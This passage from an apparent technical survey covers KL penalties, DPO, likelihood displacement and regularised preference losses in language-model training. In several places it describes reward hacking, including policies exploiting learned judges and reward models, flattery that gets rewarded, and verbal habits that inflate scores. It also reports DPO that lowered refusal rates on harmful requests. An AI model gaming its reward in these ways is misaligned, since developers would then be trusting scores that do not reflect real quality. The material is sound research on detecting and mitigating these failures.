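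They also prove a lower bound on the proxy's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts preferences than the true reward would. If some pairs of similar answers differ by more than 4 points in proxy reward but by at most 1 point in true reward, the excess loss is at least 0.126 nats times the share of such pairs among the policy's answers. But the argument connecting flat regions to fewer such pairs assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

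The assumption that similar answers deserve similar rewards is also less reliable in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a scorer may have broad regions where it is consistently wrong, and gradient regularisation could then steer the policy toward the error. They saw no such case, but a reward model that gives high scores to flattery in almost any wording might be one.

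### When the reference policy already makes the mistake

A KL penalty can also preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model's only possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so the researchers could compute every probability exactly.

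For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers included some of these wrong answers in the supervised training data, so the initial policy already gives them occasionally. Its accuracy is 44%, and an average of 12.8% of its accepted answers per problem are wrong.

In one condition, each problem had its own wrong answer that the reward accepted. Training without a KL penalty reached an accuracy of 97.8%, but raising β to 0.3 reduced this to 82.1%. Accuracy fell because the correct answer and the accepted wrong one both earn a reward of 1, so the penalised optimum keeps their relative odds under the reference policy. With any nonzero penalty, however weak, about 12.8% of accepted answers remain wrong at the optimum, which limits accuracy to about 87%.

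Training without the penalty did better because the problems shared the network's parameters. The checker rejected each of these wrong answers on the other 63 problems, and every rejection made the answer less likely on all the problems. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered on how many problems the checker accepted the same mistake.

The effect reverses if the checker accepts the same wrong answer on every problem, because training on each problem then reinforces the same mistake. With plain gradient steps and no KL penalty, accuracy fell to zero. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, most of the policy's accepted answers would have stayed correct. The penalty therefore helps when a larger share of accepted answers is correct under the reference policy than would be after training without the penalty.

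The setting is highly artificial. Answers have only two digits, the errors were planted, and a shared mistake is always exactly the same string, whereas a real model might express a shared bad habit in many ways. The benefit of training without a penalty also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates with the Adam optimiser, even a mistake accepted on only one problem became more common. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in large models.

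### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how likely the exploit is under the reference policy. Brackets and invented tags are rare in ordinary answers to mathematics problems, so a policy that uses them constantly incurs a large KL penalty. In the multiplication task, the reference policy already made the planted errors, so staying close to it preserved them.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on clinical counselling and creative writing, using reward models that predict human preferences. The training loss included a KL regulariser from Kimi K2.5, another 2026 language model. The reward models' scores rose throughout training, but scores on independent benchmarks fell from their peaks, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing.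 By the end, about 60% of counselling replies started with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

Such habits can spread with little KL divergence. If the reference policy starts 1% of its replies with "Okay", raising that to 60% takes only about 2.1 nats. If it uses "galactic" in one story in a thousand, putting the word in every story takes 6.9 nats. A total budget of 10 nats would allow either habit. Baldo and colleagues did not vary the KL regulariser, so their results don't show how much worse training would have been without it.

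The proposed remedy changes the reward. Every five training steps, another language model looks for behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies these penalties to each answer. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5, although the reward models' scores were lower than before.

The effective strength of the penalty also differs between experiments. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used divides score differences by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If the standard deviation is one point, a penalty weight of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 points per nat. At the optimum, each extra point from the judge multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the running example, the penalty was already too weak to stop the exploit when each extra point multiplied the odds by e.

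All four penalty weights in the judge experiment were therefore probably too weak to make the penalised optimum safe. The experiment shows that these weights gave little protection, but not that every weight would fail, because a strong enough penalty would have stopped the hacking by keeping the policy almost unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for each AlpacaFarm setting, which gave the penalty a better chance of working.

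The choice of comparison policy matters just as much, because the same result can support three different conclusions about the penalty. In the running example, the penalised optimum at β = 2 is far better than an unpenalised policy trained to the end, but worse than both the reference policy and an unpenalised policy whose training stops at the same KL.

On GSM8K, the model trained with a KL penalty reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 1.9% for the model trained without one and 37.5% for the original model before reinforcement learning. The gain was therefore 53.6 points over unconstrained training, but only 18 points over the original model. An early checkpoint from the unconstrained run might have scored higher than the original model.

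The AlpacaFarm results are stronger evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping based on the training win rate in all of these runs, and the KL penalty still scored 4 to 9 points higher than unconstrained training. If the penalty had no effect on the relation between KL and quality, stopping an unconstrained run at a good point should have given a similar result. The difference from the 2022 finding may come from the training settings, as Gao and colleagues warned. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences and judged the results, so neither finding is based on human ratings.

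### Why reasoning-model developers dropped the penalty

Training on mathematics and programming made the KL penalty seem less necessary, because a program can check the final answer. Such checks can be wrong, but they are harder to exploit than a learned preference model. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 GLM-4.5 and Olmo reports as examples of recipes without the penalty, and a Kimi report from the same year as an example of one that kept it for stability.

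The penalty also takes extra computation and can limit learning. To solve difficult problems, a policy may need to write answers that the reference policy almost never would. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy under a penalty with coefficient β has exp(1/β) times the reference policy's odds of answering correctly.

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The penalised optimum solves it only 2.7% of the time at β = 0.3, but 96% of the time at β = 0.1. In principle, then, a weak penalty can still allow large gains. In practice, it can slow training and can also leave the policy less accurate, as with the 8-point loss in the 0.5B GSM8K experiment.

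Use of KL penalties was still mixed in 2026. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it hadn't improved results, even though their judges were easy to exploit. The training library that Baldo and colleagues used includes a KL regulariser in its default loss, but it limits total drift only if its reference is fixed.

### What training loses without it

A checkable reward measures only the task it checks, so it can't detect damage to the model's other abilities. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that processes images and text. They trained it with GRPO on reasoning problems, with and without a KL penalty.

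On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the model without the penalty learned faster and scored higher at most points in training. Its performance later declined, while the model with the penalty improved steadily. The model without the penalty also did consistently worse on general benchmarks, and its scores varied more during training. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the model forgetting earlier knowledge as it moved further from the reference model.

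The general benchmarks support this explanation because they test abilities outside the training task. But the comparison used one small model, and instability could also have contributed to the decline in reasoning.

Checkable rewards can also hide uneven progress on the task itself. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on a harder mathematics dataset without any constraint, its accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of problems while falling from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. Gradient regularisation improved accuracy on both groups. This comparison doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have helped, because the paper doesn't report a KL run for it.

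Hong and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of the penalty without holding back progress on difficult problems. Their method multiplies β by a factor that depends on d, the share of the model's attempts at a problem that are wrong:

1 − exp(e × (d − 1))

This reduction applies only to correct answers. If a quarter of the attempts are wrong, the factor is 0.87, and if seven in eight are wrong, it is 0.29. A rare correct answer to a hard problem therefore gets a much weaker penalty. Other developers have varied the penalty over time. Hong and colleagues describe one recipe that added it only in a second stage of training and another that gradually increased it.

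The final model scored higher than the original on the reasoning benchmark MathVista (66.2 versus 57.8) and on two benchmarks of general ability (61.3 versus 54.1, and 48.9 versus 47.6). The recipe also discouraged long wrong answers, so these gains can't all be credited to the change in the KL penalty.

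## Direct preference optimisation and falling likelihood of preferred answers

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses only recorded pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs new answers from the policy throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*. However, DPO does not measure KL during training, and the preferred answers often become less likely.

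### From the penalised optimum to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln [p\*(y)/q(y)] + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the two β ln Z terms cancel:

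r(a) − r(b) = β ln [p\*(a)/q(a)] − β ln [p\*(b)/q(b)]

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r(a) − r(b)), with the policy p that we are training in place of the unknown p\*. It then chooses p to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The loss for each pair is

−ln σ(βm), where m = ln [p(a)/q(a)] − ln [p(b)/q(b)]

We call m the margin. It is zero at the start of training, when p equals q, and the loss falls as m grows.

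In the running example, the log-ratios for the penalised optimum at β = 4 are 0.32 for the careful answer and −0.18 for the plain one, so the margin is 0.5. Multiplying by β gives 2, the difference between the two scores. With enough comparisons of these two answers, DPO can therefore learn the right odds between them without a reward model.

### How both answers can lose probability

The loss depends on p(a) and p(b) only through the margin. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.30, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. The log-ratios are −1.10 and −3.40, so the margin is 2.30. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. A policy that raised the preferred answer to 0.40 and lowered the rejected one to 0.04 would have the same loss.

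The total probability of the two answers fell from 0.60 to 0.11. The other 0.49 went to answers outside the pair, and the loss for this pair does not depend on which answers received it.

In the running example, suppose a developer collects 300 pairs by sampling from the reference policy. There is a 55% chance that no pair includes the exploit. The data then only compare the plain and careful answers, and these two policies fit the expected preferences equally well at β = 4:

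| Plain | Careful | Exploit | Margin | Reverse KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.587 | 0.413 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.83 |
| 0.059 | 0.041 | 0.900 | 0.5 | 5.9 | −8.8 |

Which of them training reaches depends on its starting point, the reference model, and on the gradient steps it takes from there. If training could adjust each answer's score separately, it would raise the careful answer's score and lower the plain one's by equal amounts, and the exploit's probability would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But the scores all depend on the same network parameters, so a step that separates two of them can also raise or lower the rest.

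### Why training on fixed data doesn't control KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, identify the part of the loss that keeps the policy near the reference. While the margin is small, the DPO loss is approximately

ln 2 − ½βm + ⅛β²m²

The middle term increases the margin, and the squared term pulls it back toward zero. The gradient of the reverse KL has the same squared form, as with the K2 estimate, but it averages over answers that the current policy generates, while DPO's squared term averages over the recorded pairs. If the policy starts to give an answer that is not in the data, the reverse KL rises but the squared term may not. The squared term also doesn't restrain every change to the recorded answers, because the margin remains zero if both become ten times rarer.

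Tang and colleagues show the difference between the squared loss and the KL with a small counterexample. The reference policy and the data distribution are each a mixture of three bell curves, and training can only shift the reference policy left or right by an amount c. Both the squared loss and the KL are zero at c = 0. But the squared loss also has local minima well away from c = 0, where gradient descent could stop even though the KL is still large.

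They then trained language models to summarise text and tracked both measures. At high values of β the two rose together, but at low values the relation weakened as the policy moved away from the reference. With an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge, quality rose and then fell as KL increased, as it does in reinforcement learning. At β = 0.01, training easily reached a large KL and poor quality. DPO does have the advantage of starting at the reference policy, where the two measures agree.

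*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to poor coverage of the answers a trained policy might give. In its example, the reference policy gives only two of three possible answers. DPO can fit the preferences between those two almost perfectly while making both slightly too improbable. The remaining probability then goes to the third answer, which the reference policy never gives, so the reverse KL is infinite. Ruling this out requires a reference policy that covers every answer any possible policy might give.

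Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs less data coverage than DPO. If the scores lie between −R and R, the KL of the penalised optimum is at most 2R/β, regardless of what the data omit. Developers can enforce this range by clipping the scores. In the running example, with R = 10 and β = 4, the bound is 5 nats. This is a weak safeguard, because the policy that gives the exploit three times out of four has a KL of only 4.62 nats.

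Song and colleagues' own method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the reverse KL, which it estimates from new answers without labels. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

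HyPO reduced the drift and improved the summaries, but its win rates were still below PPO's. It is also more complex than DPO because the policy has to generate answers during training.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimising the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this claim, showing that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the best KL-penalised policy for the reward function that best fits the same preference pairs. But this result concerns the global optimum, which training may not reach. Song and colleagues point out that the usual argument also requires DPO's implied reward to be correct for every answer. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over answers like those in the data.

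The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if training can set every answer's probability separately, each policy corresponds to essentially one reward function. In a restricted network, many reward functions can lead to the same RLHF policy, and DPO's formula no longer identifies the right one. However, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case with a restricted set of policies in which RLHF earns more true reward, and another in which DPO does.

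Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. At the penalised optimum, the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are

ln [q(a)/q(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer, this sum can be negative, in which case the optimal policy favours that answer too. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the sum is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they say, DPO only improves the policy relative to the reference. Training can then lower the loss while the policy still favours the rejected answer.

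The "only if" seems too strong, because the derivation of the DPO loss works whether the sum is positive or negative. The running example violates the condition at β = 4, where the optimum gives the plain answer more often than the careful one. With enough comparisons, DPO would still learn the same odds between the two answers. Both methods keep some of the reference policy's bias here because the optimum of their shared objective keeps it.

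Yang and colleagues' concern about optimisation is more convincing, at least for large β. DPO gives each pair a gradient weight of σ(−βm), which is 50% at the start and falls as the margin m grows. If the reference makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, m must reach 4.6 before the two are equally likely. By then the weight is 1% at β = 1, so training may stall, but it is still 39% at β = 0.1.

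Their remedy is to require a larger margin in the loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, compared with 28.9% when trained with DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way. This comparison doesn't show whether the pairs that violate the condition caused DPO's lower score.

### Likelihood displacement

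Researchers have often seen preferred answers lose probability during DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers toward zero. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

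Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or conflicts between many training examples, but Razin and colleagues found it without any of these. They asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and used single-token answers. After a round of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives averages over ten prompts, measured at the point in training where the preferred token's probability had fallen the most.

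| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the preferred token lost probability to harmless variants of itself, but when their meanings were similar, it often lost probability to tokens with the opposite meaning.

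### Why similar answers cause it

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its *hidden vector*. It also has a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If these two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including the meaning both tokens express.

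We can see this with invented vectors of two numbers, where the first measures agreement and the second mildness. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" be (−3, 0) and "Yes" be (2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which points toward agreement as well as mildness. Moving the hidden vector by half this amount raises the score of "Yes" by 1.5, and lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.5.

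| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.51 |

"No" used to be twice as likely as "Never" and is now more than five times as likely, so the DPO loss has improved, even though the most likely answer is now "Yes".

For longer answers, the hidden vectors at each token matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

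CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot is the inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The formula comes from an analysis that treats hidden vectors as freely trainable, with its varying coefficients all set to 1.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

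Longer rejected answers tend to raise the raw CHES score because hidden vectors usually have positive inner products with one another. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length when they used the score to filter data.

### Training to refuse that made models comply

Displacement can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked which ones were refusals. A refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a small reward model picked the better one.

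On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training encouraged the models to be helpful, so the drop wasn't a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs resembles teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The training reduced the probability of the preferred refusals, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. Pairs of two refusals, or of two answers that complied, tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of answers that complied, lowered refusal rates as training on the full dataset had.

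Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO on a separate set of human-rated answers from a variety of models caused no displacement either.

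The filtering results are good evidence that similar pairs caused the problem in these two models. But the filter discards at least 85% of the data, and the experiment tested only refusals. A developer with a much broader dataset might lose useful examples by filtering this heavily.

### Where the lost probability goes

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculated how one small DPO step changes each answer's probability. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, the preferred answer loses probability when

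g⁺ · g⁻ > g⁺ · g⁺

This condition has the same form as a positive CHES score, with gradients in place of hidden vectors. It can hold only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the preferred one's and points in a similar direction. Whether it holds can also change during training. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the preferred answer's probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's probability fell throughout.

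Jian and colleagues also state a theorem that if the preferred answer loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was most likely before the step. To test this, they asked the same Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers. They left the model's most likely answer out of the data, but that answer still gained probability.

This experiment supports only part of the theorem, because the correct answers also became more likely. The theorem also can't cover every case. In the OLMo test, "No" began as the most likely token, with a probability of 0.85, and still fell to 0.01. Lost probability may go to mistakes that the reference model already favours, but Razin and colleagues' results show that it can also go to answers the model rarely gave before.

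*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern, *squeezing*, in which the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. It also reports that low-probability answers can lose disproportionately more probability.

### When a fall is harmless

A preferred answer is usually one of many good answers to a prompt. If its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the lost probability goes to rewordings with the same content, users lose nothing. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with versions of the preferred answer that had different synonyms, phrasing or punctuation. One training step made both the preferred answer and these versions more likely, while the probability of unrelated answers hardly changed. The paper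 suggests that this spillover may contribute to displacement.

Preferred answers sometimes need to become less likely, because if the best answer never appeared in the data, the policy has to take probability from recorded answers to produce it more often. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 answers described by 16 numerical features and preference data on only 50 of them, which did not include the best answer. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of preferred answers and raised that of the best one, because the features it shared with the recorded answers indicated its quality.

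This benefit depended on the answers sharing features. In a second simulation they shared none, so comparisons between some answers gave no information about the rest. DPO still moved probability to answers outside the data, including bad ones.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there. The preferred answers' log-probabilities can't show whether it is, because they look the same whether a good rewording or a harmful answer has become more likely. To find out, developers have to sample answers from the trained policy and check their quality.

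## Adding a likelihood term for good answers

If preferred answers lose too much probability during preference training, an obvious fix is to add a loss that keeps them probable. Developers used such a likelihood term before DPO existed, to keep a model from losing abilities that its reward did not measure.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

InstructGPT's developers already penalised the KL from the SFT model at every token, but their models still got worse at some public language benchmarks. Their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a fix that mixes ordinary pretraining text into PPO. Training then maximises the sum of two averages:

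- over the policy's own answers, r(y) − β ln [p(y)/q(y)]
- over pretraining text, γ ln p(x)

The KL penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covers the much wider range of writing in GPT-3's original data. The pretraining term can also restore abilities that the SFT model had lost, which a KL penalty toward that model can't do. The developers reported that mixing in pretraining data worked better than raising the KL coefficient.

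Adding the pretraining term made little difference to which answers people preferred. On prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the larger models did slightly worse with the term than without it. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, the smallest trained with the term, was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The term was meant to preserve general abilities, so these results are weak evidence about whether it prevents reward hacking.

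### DPO with a supervised loss

For DPO, the natural text to protect is the preferred answers themselves. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). Its loss is

DPO loss + ηβ × (average of −ln p(y) over a baseline policy's answers)

The baseline policy can be any source of answers that the preference data cover well. The experiments used the preferred answers in the dataset, which makes the second term the usual supervised fine-tuning loss.

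Their example of why the supervised loss helps has three answers, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the best answer beats the middle one. A policy that minimises the DPO loss alone could still give the worst answer half the time. With the supervised loss added, the optimal policy gives the best answer every time.

### Why this amounts to planning for the worst reward model

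Many reward models fit the same preference data almost equally well, but they disagree about answers that the data barely cover. Liu and colleagues start from a cautious objective that chooses the policy p that does best under the least favourable reward model r:

maximise over p, minimise over r: η × [average r under p − average r under the baseline − β KL(p‖q)] + L(r)

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward model on the recorded preferences. It keeps the minimisation from selecting a reward model that contradicts the data, and η sets how much misfit is acceptable to lower the policy's score. If the pairs in the running example compare only the plain and careful answers, a reward model can give the exploit a very low score without fitting the data any worse, so the cautious policy avoids the exploit.

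Three steps turn this objective into the RPO loss:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is valid under regularity conditions on the set of reward models, which a compact, convex set satisfies.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is the usual penalised optimum p\*, and the largest value of the average reward minus the KL penalty is β ln Z. What remains to minimise is η × [β ln Z − average r under the baseline] + L(r).
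3. Write the reward as r(y) = β ln [p\*(y)/q(y)] + β ln Z, as in the derivation of DPO. The β ln Z terms cancel. The bracket becomes β times the baseline's average of −ln p\*(y), plus a constant, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

The supervised loss is thus what remains of the search for the worst reward model.

This argument leads to a guarantee if the data cover the policy that we want to match. Liu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C. For each candidate reward model, they take its error in comparing that policy with the baseline and divide it by its root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. C is the largest such ratio, or zero if none is positive. It must be finite for the policy we want to match, but it may be infinite for others, including policies that give the exploit. With high probability, the trained policy's true reward then falls short of the matched policy's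 by at most

[(√6/4) × (1 + e^R)² × (C² + 1) × ι + KL] / √N

Here N is the number of pairs, R is the highest possible reward, ι grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward models, and KL is the matched policy's divergence from the reference.

The bound halves when the amount of data quadruples, but it can be extremely loose. The factor (1 + e^R)² is about 14 when R = 1 and 485 million when R = 10. At R = 10, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point could take on the order of 10¹⁷ pairs. The proof also sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight on the supervised loss shrinks as 1/N. That makes sense, since a bad reward model is less likely to fit a larger dataset. But the proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that it explains people's choices.

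The researchers tested RPO on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, changing only the loss. They used GPT-4 to compare 150 pairs of answers for each model.

| Measure | First model, DPO | First model, RPO | Second model, DPO | Second model, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, RPO against DPO | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
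| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

With 150 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about eight points, so neither win rate clearly differs from 50%. The differences are small but all favour RPO. RPO had a clearer effect on likelihood, keeping the log-probability of preferred answers notably higher throughout training.

### Other repairs for a falling preferred answer

Other methods limit the fall in different ways. As before, a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, and m is DPO's margin.

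*DPO-Positive*, introduced by Pal and colleagues in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy:

−ln σ(β(m − λ max(0, ln [q(a)/p(a)])))

The penalty disappears as soon as the preferred answer is back at its original probability.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, start from the observation that DPO sets only one condition on two probabilities. They add a second condition, which keeps a combined measure of the two at its reference value. One version uses the sum of their logarithms and the other uses the sum of the probabilities. The corresponding penalties are

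- λ × (ln [p(a)/q(a)] + ln [p(b)/q(b)])²
- λ × (ln [(p(a) + p(b))/(q(a) + q(b))])²

If the policy met either condition exactly and reached the target margin, the preferred answer would have to become more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the penalties encourage this without guaranteeing it.

The third method is the 2026 loss by Yang and colleagues, which requires a larger margin for each pair:

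−ln σ(βm − γ[1/q(a) + 1/q(b)])

The extra margin depends on the reference policy's probabilities and stays fixed during training. The formula needs rescaling for long answers because 1/q would otherwise dominate the loss. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, 1/q is about 10³⁰.

The table compares these methods on the earlier example, in which both answers start at a probability of 0.30 and two outcomes have the same DPO margin of 2.30. In the first outcome, the preferred answer falls to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. In the second, the preferred answer rises to 0.40 and the rejected one falls to 0.04. The table gives each added term before multiplying by its weight, except for the reference margin, where γ = 0.25.

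| Added term | At the start | Preferred answer falls to 0.10 | Preferred answer rises to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| DPO-Positive | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| C-3DPO, sum of logarithms | 0 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| C-3DPO, sum of probabilities | 0 | 2.88 | 0.10 |
| Reference margin | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The first four terms favour the second outcome. The reference margin treats both outcomes the same because its loss still depends only on the gap between the answers. It can prevent training from stopping at too small a gap, but it does not penalise a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood.

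The effect of these terms also depends on their weights. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the first outcome still has a lower DPO-Positive loss than the starting policy (0.26 against 0.69), and λ must exceed about 2.1 before its loss is higher. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, at which the fall to 0.10 would add only 0.005 to the RPO loss. A term this small can still favor one of two policies with equal DPO loss, and it matters more for long answers, whose log-probabilities can fall much further.

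C-3DPO's logarithmic version also penalises the second outcome, because the rejected answer's log-probability fell by more than the preferred answer's rose. Meeting its condition exactly at this margin would require probabilities of 0.95 and 0.09, which add up to more than 1. This problem disappears for full-length answers, whose probabilities are tiny. The logarithmic version did better than the other version in the experiments. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, it beat DPO, DPO-Positive and two other methods designed to stop the fall on MT-Bench. With a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, it also beat DPO.

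None of these terms depends on which answers gain the lost probability. The second C-3DPO condition protects the running example, because holding the plain and careful answers at a combined 99.9% leaves only 0.1% for the exploit. But in a language model, two recorded answers account for almost none of the total probability, so the condition leaves nearly all of it free to move among other answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead penalises one answer that is likely to gain probability, the one the reference model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In the running example that is the plain answer, so the penalty would not apply to the exploit.

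### What forward KL and reverse KL charge for

A likelihood term on demonstrations equals forward KL plus a constant, so giving probability to an answer outside the data affects the term only by leaving less probability for the recorded answers.

Suppose that the demonstrations follow the reference policy's probabilities and that the exploit rises from 0.1% to 5%, reducing the other two answers proportionally. The true reward falls from 1.59 to about 1.0. It would fall by about the same amount if the careful answer dropped from 29.9% to 0.3% while the plain answer gained.

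| Change | True reward | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit rises from 0.1% to 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Exploit rises from 0.0001% to 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Careful answer falls from 29.9% to 0.3% | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.34 |

Forward KL penalizes forgetting the careful answer over 20 times as much as adopting the exploit. Its penalty for the exploit is the same whether the reference model gave it once in a thousand answers or once in a million, while reverse KL's penalty is larger when the exploit was rarer.

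Evidence in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised training, although we might expect the opposite because supervised training minimises forward KL. In a 2025 experiment he describes, Chu and colleagues trained models on a navigation task with absolute directions and tested them with relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. In a second 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning matched or exceeded the gains of supervised training on new tasks and caused much less forgetting.

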